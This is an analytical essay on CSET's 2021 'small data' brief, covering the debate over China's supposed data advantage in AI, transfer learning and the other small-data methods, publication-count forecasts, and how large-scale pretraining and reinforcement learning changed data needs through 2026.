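# Does an Advantage in AI Require Big Data? CSET's "Small Data" Analysis

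## The belief that data decides who leads in AI, and CSET's first replies (2018–2020)

In *Small Data's Big AI Potential*, Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021) argued that policymakers overrate large datasets as a source of strength in artificial intelligence (AI), because several ways of building AI systems need far less real-world data or far fewer labelled examples. If having the most data determines who leads in AI, the advantage goes to companies with the most users and to populous states that closely monitor their citizens, while democracies that protect privacy fall behind because of those protections.

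The three researchers wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Since January 2019, CSET has studied how new technologies affect security, and it planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. Two of its 2020 papers had already given conflicting assessments of the belief that data decides which country leads in AI.

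### Training, labels and compute

Most current AI rests on machine learning, in which a computer system improves at a task by processing data. In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, one of the two earlier CSET papers, Hwang (2020) explains this with a program that recognises cats in photographs. People first gather many pictures and mark the ones that show a cat. In a process called training, a learning algorithm then uses these pictures to produce a model, which is code that connects the look of a cat with the word "cat". If training goes well, the model also recognises cats in new pictures.

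The marked photographs are labelled data, because each comes with the right answer. The same photographs without the marks are unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper to gather because nobody has to tag it. Training also takes many calculations, and the computing power that performs them is called compute. Hwang lists four inputs: data, learning algorithms, compute, and people with the skill to set up the system and judge the result. For most applications, a developer who lacks any one of these ends up with a poor model or none.

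### The case for a Chinese advantage

The best-known argument that data decides who leads in AI comes from *AI Superpowers* (2018), by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. Lee argues that once computing power and engineering talent pass a certain threshold, the quantity of data becomes "decisive" for an algorithm's accuracy (quoted in Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, 2020). He also argues that China had passed that threshold. According to Coyne's summary of the book in *China's oceans of everyday data* (2020), China had plenty of well-trained engineers, many of them back from study and work abroad, and powerful computing had become available everywhere, much of it built in Chinese factories. The remaining factor was data, and China's online economy was producing "oceans of new data about the real world".

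Lee's widely repeated summary was that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports that Lee, in a talk on the book at New York University, predicted that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. In a May 2020 interview with Project Syndicate, Lee listed "huge data sets" first among China's strengths, but also named young technical talent, aggressive entrepreneurs and supportive government policy.

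By then the idea had become common among American security analysts. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (Schneier, 2019) described the "conventional version" of the story, in which the United States holds itself back by limiting data collection while an unrestrained surveillance state feeds everything it gathers into increasingly powerful systems.

Its supporters usually gave three reasons. China has about 1.4 billion people to collect data on. It also collects more data on each person, through mobile payments, connected devices and state surveillance. And weak privacy protection lets the state demand data from companies or give them its own. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), an academic version of the argument, treats giving government data to domestic technology firms as a subsidy, one that the Chinese government was already increasingly using. Better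 AI then improves the state's surveillance, which yields more data for AI, a cycle that a democracy could not match by hiring better engineers.

Technical research at the time also gave the argument some support. Tucker and colleagues cite several studies in which performance kept rising with the amount of data, along a regular mathematical curve, as long as the model grew too. In an experiment that held the model's size fixed, more data helped only slightly. More data was therefore useful mainly to those who could also afford larger models.

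In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) compared China, the European Union and the United States on 30 metrics worth 100 points, and gave data a quarter of those points. The United States came first with 44.2 points, ahead of China with 32.3 and the European Union with 23.5, but China led in two of the six categories, adoption and data. For most metrics, each region received points in proportion to its share of the three-way total. China had 394 million of the 680 million fixed broadband subscriptions, for example, so it received 2.3 of the 4 points for that metric. Where no such count existed, the researchers ranked the three regions and gave points by rank.

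| Data metric | Points available | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadband subscriptions | 4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| People using mobile payments | 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Data from connected devices | 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "Productivity" data | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Electronic health records (rank) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Mapping data (rank) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Genetic data (rank) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
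| Regulatory barriers (rank) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 25 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The table supports the belief less well than its totals suggest. China leads the United States by 3.5 points overall, but by 3.9 points in the first two rows alone, which count people and connections as a stand-in for the data a population might produce. Only two of the metrics measure the volume of data, and the United States leads on their combined total, with 1,035 million terabytes to China's 836 million. The United States also ranked first for health records, maps and genetic data, the three specific kinds of data in the list.

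Castro and colleagues also published a version adjusted for the size of each region, in which the United States leads on data by 11.0 points to 7.9. That is a weaker objection to Lee, because his argument is about the total data available for training, not the amount per head. The scores in other categories are harder to reconcile with his argument. China scored 2.1 points to the United States' 6.7 on talent, and 2.5 to 6.0 on hardware. These scores are not evidence that talent and chips had stopped mattering, though a country can pass a threshold without catching up with the leader. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation's January update, still ranked the United States first overall with 44.6 points, though the index covers much more than the business AI in Lee's forecast.

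James Ryseff, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, disputed the reliance on population in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020). He argued that comparing 330 million Americans with more than a billion Chinese was the wrong comparison, because Google and Facebook collect data from users across Europe, Latin America, Africa and most of Asia, while Baidu and WeChat have few users outside China. American firms therefore had more data, and more varied data, he wrote, and a system trained only on Chinese data would struggle abroad. This answers the first of the three reasons fairly well but the third much less, since the American government does not necessarily have access to the data Google holds.

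### "Messier than Oil": the data has to fit the use

CSET's most direct reply to Lee, published in July 2020, was *Messier than Oil* (Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn, 2020), which challenged the comparison of data to oil. Chahal and her colleagues granted that the Chinese government appears to have vast quantities of data, but asked whether raw data turns into an advantage, and in particular whether it would speed up China's development of AI-enabled weapons relative to the United States.

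Their main answer was that national totals are the wrong thing to measure. Oil is much the same whoever burns it, but data that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another, so a comparison that ignores the application is of little use to a policymaker. What matters, they argued, is which country first reaches what they call the experimentation phase for a given application, when the relevant data is stored digitally, cleaned, converted into a usable form, labelled and ready for training an algorithm. That country can move faster towards a working system, and it may not be the one with the larger archive.

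They were more definite about weapons. They thought China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give it an edge in military operations, because military systems need data from the environments in which they will work, and commercial data and models were hard to transfer. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter The Batch, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which traffic data from civilian self-driving cars would not help to cross a landscape full of shell holes. According to the summary, the paper also found that no country had a clear advantage in military AI.

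Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, made a similar argument in public. He said data is not "a general-purpose resource" in connection with a report that called China's advantages in AI development and data access greatly exaggerated. CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* covers that report.

This reply covers only military AI, and Ryseff complained that the CSET analysts still took for granted that China's size would give its companies the advantage in commercial data. The reply also depends on models transferring badly from civilian to military tasks, which was a judgement about the techniques of 2020. Transfer learning, in which developers train a model where data is plentiful and then adapt it to a task with little data, is one way to make such transfers work, and the 2021 brief, which Chahal co-wrote, would single it out as especially promising. If it worked well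 enough for military purposes, commercial data might matter to armies. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn wrote that certain new approaches might make big real-world datasets less relevant, but that it remained unclear whether those approaches would suit military needs.

### Hwang's terrain strategy: change the technology

In a June 2020 paper, Tim Hwang started from the opposite assumption, that authoritarian states have an edge in machine learning, all else being equal. He asked how democracies could respond without giving up their values.

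For Hwang, the "data advantage" lies in how easily a government can get training data when it needs it, rather than how much it holds. Authoritarian states often have surveillance systems in place already, and few laws to stop them from compelling companies to share data. They can also deploy a new system without public consent, then improve it with the data it collects. Because surveillance helps such governments stay in power, they have a stronger motive to pay for the technology.

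Facial recognition was Hwang's main evidence. The Chinese company SenseTime's work with the government gave it access to large collections of faces and the chance to test its products at scale. American developers faced critical research on racial and gender bias, hostile press coverage, city bans and proposed federal laws on consent. Hwang expected Chinese firms to stay ahead in this field for the foreseeable future, but he noted that some surveillance schemes had worked far less well than commentators claimed.

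One response would be for democracies to loosen their own privacy rules. Hwang thought this slow, costly and in some cases a sacrifice of the values at stake, and proposed a "terrain strategy" instead. Researchers' choices shape what machine learning needs, so a government that pays for the right research can tilt the competition towards its own strengths. Part of the money would go to making AI more acceptable to democratic publics and to undermining its use for social control. The part that concerns data would go to three kinds of method:

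- Few-shot learning trains a system on far fewer examples than usual.
- Simulation replaces real trials with virtual ones, so that a robot arm, for example, can practise its grip in software.
- In self-play, a system learns by competing against itself. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, on 30 million moves from human games. The successor, AlphaZero, used none.

Hwang thought public money was necessary because companies such as Google and Facebook already had huge datasets and little reason to make them less valuable.

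Hwang expected this to bring only a "narrow parity", and not to cancel the authoritarian advantage in every area. Simulation works where people understand the rules of what they are simulating. A drone trained in a virtual world without wind may fly badly in a real one, and nobody has a good simulation of human emotion or crowd behaviour. Many of these methods also reduce the need for real-world data by using more compute, so a democracy that followed the strategy would need plenty of affordable computing power. This fits poorly with Lee's view that everyone already had compute.

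### Where the two papers part

Both CSET papers reject the raw total of data as a measure, which narrows their disagreement but does not remove it. Hwang held that authoritarian states have a general edge that democracies must work to offset. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn held that nobody can establish a data advantage without first naming the application, and they doubted that China's commercial data gave it one in military operations.

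Much of the difference between the papers comes from the cases they chose. Facial recognition is close to the strongest case for the belief that data decides who leads, because the faces a police state collects are exactly the data the product needs. By the test in "Messier than Oil", China could well have reached the experimentation phase first in facial recognition. Battlefield systems are close to the weakest case, since shopping and payment records have little to do with them. Neither case settles whether data gives an advantage in the many applications between these two. On that question the more cautious paper is more convincing, because Hwang's evidence for a general advantage comes mostly from one industry.

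In the 2021 brief, Chahal and colleagues cited "Messier than Oil" for the point that different AI systems need different types of data, and Hwang in a note on China's supposed advantage. They observed in the note that raw data is not the only thing that counts, and added that if big data does favour China, democracies have all the more reason to develop methods that need less of it. They could therefore recommend the same research whichever of the earlier papers was right, and they claimed only that China's advantage was "less true than is often assumed".

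## The 2021 brief: its argument, its five methods and its publication data

Chahal and colleagues define small data approaches as AI methods that do not require "massive labeled datasets or data collected from real-world interactions". A method qualifies if it needs only a few labelled examples, even if it also uses a mass of unlabelled ones, or if it generates its own data, even in enormous quantities. "Small" is therefore a loose name, and the three researchers admit that the category is not clean-cut.

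Chahal and her colleagues wrote for policymakers, and they accept part of what policymakers believed. They agree that big data played an "undeniable" role in the AI boom of the 2010s and that many systems still depended on it in 2021, but they think it is a mistake to assume that all AI will always need it. Government bodies often hear that they must digitise, clean and label large amounts of data before they can use AI. Chahal and her colleagues see some merit in that advice, but argue that agencies can also make progress without huge spending on data.

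### The five methods

The brief sorts the research into five categories, which overlap and do not cover everything.

**Transfer learning** trains a model on a task with plentiful data, then on a related task with little. For example, a developer building an app to identify rare birds may have only a handful of labelled photos of each species. The developer can first train a model on ImageNet, a database of millions of images sorted into thousands of categories. Once the model can tell dogs from cats and sparrows from swallows, the developer continues training it on the rare birds. The model has already learned much of what it needs to classify images, so it needs fewer photos of the rare birds.

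This second round of training is called fine-tuning, though Chahal and Toner use the word for the whole method in their October 2021 Scientific American opinion article, *‘Small Data’ Are Also Crucial for Machine Learning*. They describe researchers in Bangalore who started from an ImageNet model and taught it to locate kidneys in ultrasound images with only 45 training examples. Another team improved a German speech recogniser by starting from an English one. The method works poorly when the two tasks are too different, and Chahal and Toner name medical imaging as a field where this causes trouble, despite the kidney result. Someone also has to build the large dataset first, although many developers can then use it.

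**Data labelling** methods are useful when there are many examples but few labels. Some generate labels automatically. Others, known as active learning, identify the examples most worth labelling. One team studying skin cancer trained a model on 100 labelled photos of cancerous and healthy skin. The system then selected from a larger pool the 100 additional photos that would help most in telling the two apart, and people had to label only these.

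**Artificial data** expands a small dataset with new examples. A developer can crop or rotate existing pictures. In a more ambitious case, computer vision researchers took 3D models of everyday objects, made with ordinary design software, and rendered them as realistic images to add to a collection of photos. Such methods rest on strong assumptions about what the missing data would look like, and the quality of the results depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

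**Bayesian methods** begin with what people already know about a problem, written in mathematical form, and revise it as data comes in. Researchers have used them to build a system for monitoring earthquakes and nuclear tests, which started with the findings of seismology so that the model did not have to learn them from data. Bayesian methods also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. That helps when data is scarce, because it shows which new measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

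**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by trial and error. A program learning a video game such as Pong or StarCraft starts with little or no knowledge of how to play, tries different moves, and adjusts according to the points it scores. Of the five methods, this one fits the name "small data" least well. Chahal and her colleagues concede that such systems often learn from large amounts of data and need immense computing resources, but they include the method because the system usually generates its data during training, often in a simulation, so nobody has to collect and label it beforehand.

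### Four claimed benefits, and the limits of one

The benefit most relevant to competition is a narrower gap between large and small entities. As large datasets became more valuable, observers worried that AI would divide organisations into "haves", such as the big technology companies, and "have-nots" that could not afford to collect, store and process so much data. According to the brief, smaller organisations face lower barriers to entry "on the data front" if they can apply AI with less data.

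Two endnotes spell out the large reservation in those last four words. According to note 14, a lack of compute and rare expertise may still prevent smaller actors from closing the gap. Note 15 adds that having plenty of relevant data for a specific task will probably remain useful in many circumstances. So a hospital with 45 ultrasound scans might build a kidney detector that it could not have built before, while a company with 45,000 scans and more computing power could still build a better one. The claim is about which organisations and countries can take part, and it leaves open how they will rank. The brief does not discuss what easier access would mean for armed or criminal groups.

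The other three benefits are more practical:

- Organisations would have less reason to collect personal data, since some methods use invented records or simulations in place of real people's. The authors do not expect this to solve every privacy problem.
- AI could help where few records exist, for example in forecasting eruptions of volcanoes that rarely erupt, or in predicting disease among people without electronic health records.
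- Large organisations with disordered archives, such as the US Department of Defense, would have less data to clean. Transfer learning helps here only if the related dataset is itself clean, but one cleaned dataset can serve several projects.

Toner went further than the brief in an interview with Politico's newsletter AI: Decoded. She said she and Chahal hoped to "mythbust a little" about the idea in Washington that data is a huge strategic asset and that China's supposed access to more of it puts the United States at a disadvantage. "We think that both of those points are not actually correct," she added. The brief calls the conventional view "not completely inaccurate" and does not estimate how much data either country holds. Chahal stayed closer to the evidence in the same interview, saying that an advantage depends less on the raw data a huge population generates than on "what you do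 with that data".

### What the publication data covers

The second half of the brief covers research papers. CSET had collected 109.8 million papers in several languages, which it estimated to be roughly 90 percent of the world's scholarly output. It had grouped them into clusters by their citations, so papers that cite one another tend to be in the same cluster.

To find the relevant clusters, Chahal and colleagues worked with technical experts on a list of key phrases for each category. For transfer learning, the phrases were "transfer learning", "zero-shot learning", "one-shot learning" and "few-shot learning". The last three mean learning a task from no examples, one example or a few. The team selected clusters in which at least one phrase appeared in 10 percent or more of the papers. They then removed 91 that were clearly off the subject, including some on "active learning" as a classroom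 technique, which left 150 clusters with 80,324 papers from 2010 to 2020.

| Category | Clusters | Papers | Share of all papers | AI papers in the average cluster | Country with most papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 9 | 8,102 | 10% | 78% | China |
| Data labelling | 16 | 11,405 | 14% | 74% | China |
| Artificial data | 4 | 1,433 | 2% | 45% | US |
| Bayesian methods | 78 | 32,247 | 40% | 41% | US |
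| Reinforcement learning | 43 | 27,137 | 34% | 63% | US |

Every paper in a selected cluster counts towards that cluster's category, even if it never mentions the phrase. The authors call their analysis "exploratory rather than definitive", and the composition of the sample supports that caution. About 74 percent of the papers come from Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning, the two categories that fit the term "small data" least well. The authors included a broad range of Bayesian research, knowing that some of it uses large datasets, and in the average Bayesian cluster fewer than half the papers are about AI. Transfer learning, on which the brief's main conclusions rest, accounts for about 10 percent of the papers.

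### The United States, China and the funders

China published the most papers on transfer learning and data labelling, and the United States published the most in the other three categories. The United States does better on citations, which are a rough sign of how much other researchers use a paper. Chahal and her colleagues adjusted citation counts for the age of each paper, since older papers have had longer to be cited. On this measure the United States ranks first in all five categories, while China ranks second in four and seventh in Bayesian methods. These rankings include the corrections that CSET (2021) made to some of the citation figures on 29 September because of an error in its code.

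The brief's statement that China holds "a small but growing lead" in transfer learning is therefore true only of the number of papers. On the h-index, which combines the number of papers with how often researchers cite them, China also falls to second place in transfer learning, though it keeps first place in data labelling. Another weakness of the country totals is that they count a paper with American and British authors once for each country, which may help explain why all the other countries in the top ten are American allies or partners.

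Even a perfect count of papers would measure research activity, which is not the same as national power. Anyone can use published methods, so a country can lead in papers on transfer learning while companies elsewhere use it most successfully. The count does weaken any suggestion that small data methods are a particularly American or democratic strength, because Chinese researchers were already working on all five.

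The authors knew the type of funder for only about 20 to 30 percent of the papers. Among those papers, governments worldwide paid for a larger share of small data research than of AI research in general. The US government, however, paid for a smaller share of small data research than of AI research overall, while American companies paid for a larger share. From this the authors tentatively concluded that transfer learning might be a good target for more federal money.

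The 2021 brief offers two possible explanations for the American pattern: the government did not treat these fields as a priority, or companies were already investing heavily in them. The case for public funding is much stronger if the first explanation is right. The American figures also fit poorly with Hwang's worry that data-rich companies had little reason to fund such research, although the figures do not show which companies were funding it.

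### The forecast for 2023

The brief emphasizes transfer learning because research on it grew quickly. The field was small in 2010, and it grew faster than the other four categories in all but two of the years from 2011 to 2020. It was also the only category that CSET's model forecast to grow faster than AI research as a whole up to 2023. Chahal and her colleagues inferred that the method was "likely to work better and be more widely used in the future". That is a reasonable guess, since attention from researchers often improves a technique. But the number of papers can also grow because a subject is fashionable, or because its problems are proving hard to solve.

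The forecast itself is less direct than a growth rate. CSET ranked about 55,000 research clusters by the probability that each would see "extreme growth" between 2020 and 2023. The nine transfer learning clusters had an average rank of 3,761. To make a high rank look like a high number, the team divided 1 by the average rank and multiplied by 100,000:

1 / 3,761 × 100,000 = 26.6

This figure is the "future growth index". A category with an average rank of 7,522 would score 13.3, half as much, but that does not mean its research would grow half as fast. The method comes from *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which states that the score is meant to rank clusters and does not predict growth rates. Chahal and Toner did not make this distinction when they wrote in Scientific American that the "growth rate" of transfer learning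 would be much higher than that of AI research in general.

The brief describes extreme growth as an increase of more than 8 percent a year in a cluster's papers. In the original method, the 8 percent refers to growth in the cluster's share of the world's publications, which Klavans and colleagues equate with growth of about 10 percent in the number of papers. A formula with four weighted terms scores each cluster. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied a version of this formula to CSET's data. That version gives the most weight (0.473) to how recent the cluster's papers are and the next most (0.292) to how recently its share of world research peaked. It gives less weight to papers in leading journals and conferences and to recent citations. A field that has just grown quickly will therefore score well almost automatically, so the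 forecast adds little evidence beyond the growth already recorded.

The method's accuracy was also modest. Klavans and colleagues borrowed a test from weather forecasting, which divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. They set their standard at 25 percent, the score of a forecaster who is right about one storm warning in three and misses half of all storms. When Rahkovsky and colleagues tried the method on past years of CSET's data, it averaged 17 percent for all clusters and 19 percent for AI clusters, where results ranged from 8 to 43 percent.

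CSET later found that the model did worse in use. Its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the clusters online as the Map of Science. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10 percent of the clusters flagged by the old model went on to grow as fast as predicted. Fewer than 9 percent of clusters in the data for the replacement model belonged to the extreme-growth group, so the old model may have been little better than chance. This removes most of the reason to trust the transfer learning forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the brief averaged ranks and did not rely on a yes-or-no flag.

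Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the 2023 forecast with what happened. Making one would now be harder because CSET has changed how it groups articles into clusters. The old clusters were based on citations alone and sometimes combined articles on "wildly different themes", according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, so the new ones also use text similarity.

Other publication data gives only partial evidence. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Transfer learning is not among its 20 most prominent topics. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 to 1,202 a year, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the topic's share of all papers rose only from about 5.6 to 6.1 percent. Papers on language models increased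 much faster, from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022 to 3,720 in 2025.

ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* offers similar evidence. ETO searched the Map of Science for clusters that were very large and growing very quickly, and found 21 on AI. Its examples include language models and diffusion models, which generate images, but not transfer learning. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares each topic's paper count in 2022–2024 with its count in 2019–2021, and lists offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, among the five topics that declined most.

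This evidence does not show whether research on transfer learning grew faster than AI research as a whole. All three sources cover different papers from those in the brief, and they depend on how researchers label their work. A paper on fine-tuning a language model uses transfer learning in the brief's sense, but its authors may well label it only as language model research. The data does suggest that transfer learning, under its own name, did not become the leading topic a reader of the brief might have expected.

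### How readers used the brief

The brief's readers were mainly people who follow technology and defence policy. AI: Decoded presented it as good news for Europe, which would struggle to match American and Chinese data but could use its own more wisely. It also noted that Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands did well in the paper counts. OODA Loop's *Mergeflow CEO and OODA Network Member Florian Wolf on Small Data* (2022), a trade press interview, used the brief's five categories as a guide to the subject.

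Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at RAIN Defense+AI, applied the argument to the Pentagon in a 2023 Defense One article, *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI*. He warned that systems built on big data might need too much data and energy to support reliable military technology. He proposed that the Defense Department's new AI office first buy transfer learning systems for tasks with highly specific data and show companies that it valued such work. The office would later move towards neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the usual machine learning with methods modelled on human reasoning. Neuro-symbolic AI is not one of the brief's five categories.

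Carchidi also wrote that China's data advantage is real only "if big data AI is the only game in town". The brief does not support so strong a claim, because other methods do not remove an advantage in applications that still reward large datasets, such as the facial recognition systems that worried Hwang. By the brief's count, Chinese researchers were also publishing more than Americans on transfer learning, the method Carchidi wanted the Pentagon to buy first.

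## Training on ever more data: what became of the small data methods (2022–2026)

After 2021 the most capable AI systems stopped depending on massive labelled datasets and began to use more data than ever. Both changes came from pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In pretraining, the model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. People don't have to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

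Pretraining therefore comes close to the brief's definition of a small data approach, which allows for many unlabelled examples, but the word "small" no longer fits. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that the dataset used for most of GPT-2's training in 2019 contained about 9 billion tokens. GPT-3 used 300 billion a year later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Chahal and her colleagues were right that AI could do without huge labelled datasets. They never promised that the best systems would need less data overall, though a reader could easily have inferred that from their title.

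### The Chinchilla law and how much data a bigger model saves

An experiment at the AI company DeepMind gave developers a quantitative reason to train on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Earlier researchers had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the training text should grow at about the same rate.

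To test this, they trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests. They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so a lower value is better.
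- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks.

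The formula adds the two kinds of extra loss together, so a larger model can make up for scarce data only to a limited extent. The limit follows from the formula. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, and for a fixed total the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. At that point the extra loss from size is β/α times the extra loss from data, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no extra loss from size. It could therefore reach the same total with a smaller dataset, D′:

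B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5-fold. These exponents also imply that the best amount of data grows with compute to the power of 0.55, which matches the value in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and is very close to the 0.54 that Hoffmann and colleagues report. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a second fit, with both exponents at 0.353 and a saving of about 7-fold.

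An infinitely large model is far outside the range of the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula, fitted to small training runs, predicts larger ones. The formula predicted them poorly, and its errors grew with the gap in compute. The 8.5 is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

It also applies only to models that follow the Chinchilla recipe, and most current ones do not. The recipe, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use prefers a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and trains it on far more text to compensate. Patel and Han write that frontier models exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to 100 times. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, and by the same formula an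 infinitely large model could match it with about 140 times less data. Some of the industry's demand for text therefore comes from choosing to use more data in training to save compute later.

### Transfer learning, reinforcement learning and artificial data

Transfer learning, the method the brief favoured, is now built into how developers make language models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training, the stages that follow, lets the model use it. A developer with a narrow task can start from a pretrained model, much as the brief's bird-watcher started from ImageNet. Better techniques can also reduce the data needed for adaptation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency over ordinary continued training when adapting a model to mathematics.

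The original developer pays for the trillions of tokens and the compute used to train a model, so whoever adapts it can pay for a much smaller set of examples. In 2021 a developer could start from a public collection of photographs, but now only a handful of companies build the datasets behind the strongest language models.

The role of reinforcement learning has changed even more, from playing video games to the second stage of training for frontier models, where they learn to solve science problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026).

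A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their capabilities still rose over time about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, so a good part of recent progress came from outside pretraining. The research group Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, it found that faster progress coincided with heavier reinforcement learning, but also with models that use more compute on each answer. One of its four measures, based on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not targeted that kind of task with reinforcement learning.

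The model generates most of the data for this stage. It attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker picks out the successful attempts, and the developer trains the model to make such attempts more likely. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation, and notes that in one common procedure the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, all of which use compute. A reader commenting on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That is an outsider's guess, but it suggests that reinforcement learning has moved far from the small data method described in the brief.

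Artificial data overlaps with this, since the successful attempts are artificial. Developers also make text for pretraining. Patel and Han say that the leading labs use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can replace fresh human text without harming the model. They consider this question crucial because there is no second internet to train on, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. The brief had warned that artificial examples are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It helps less where quality is a matter of judgement, and labs pay people for that work.

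### Patel's case that models still learn inefficiently

Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, and that it is not clear they learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. A frontier model trains on at least 10 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many, and by his highest estimate the ratio is over a million.

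Patel anticipates the objection that evolution did the pretraining for humans. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to store the results. Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent, so this extra input cannot explain much.

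The third objection is that brains are bigger than models. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. He answers that, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. He fairly rounds an 8.5-fold reduction to 10, but that figure assumes the model being compared was trained at the Chinchilla ratio. If current models are as far beyond that ratio as he and Han say, the possible reduction is closer to 140-fold. A model now trained on 10 trillion tokens would then need some 70 billion, still about 350 times what a person takes in. His conclusion that size alone cannot close the gap still holds, but the remaining gap is much smaller than his estimate implies.

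Patel's second piece of evidence is what companies pay for. Reinforcement learning works only if a model already has some chance of producing a correct answer, and in specialised fields it often gets that chance from examples made by human experts. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects tens of billions soon, but doesn't say where the figures come from.

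This spending is in tension with the brief's suggestion that smaller organisations would face lower barriers "on the data front". Companies now commission the most expensive data, whereas Lee had in mind data that a large population produces as it goes about its day. Money and access to experts therefore matter more than the number of users. A country with many trained professionals might have an advantage here, but it would be a different advantage from the one claimed for "oceans" of consumer data.

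Patel does not think the inefficiency will stop AI from being profitable. A human who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer would be useless, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He expects the inefficiency to matter more in jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data.

### What research on scarce data has found

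Patel's claim that efficiency has stalled is harder to defend than his claim about the size of the gap. Researchers have recently made progress on learning from a fixed amount of text, usually by using more compute. The obvious way is to train on the same text several times, but *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that further passes help little after about the fourth.

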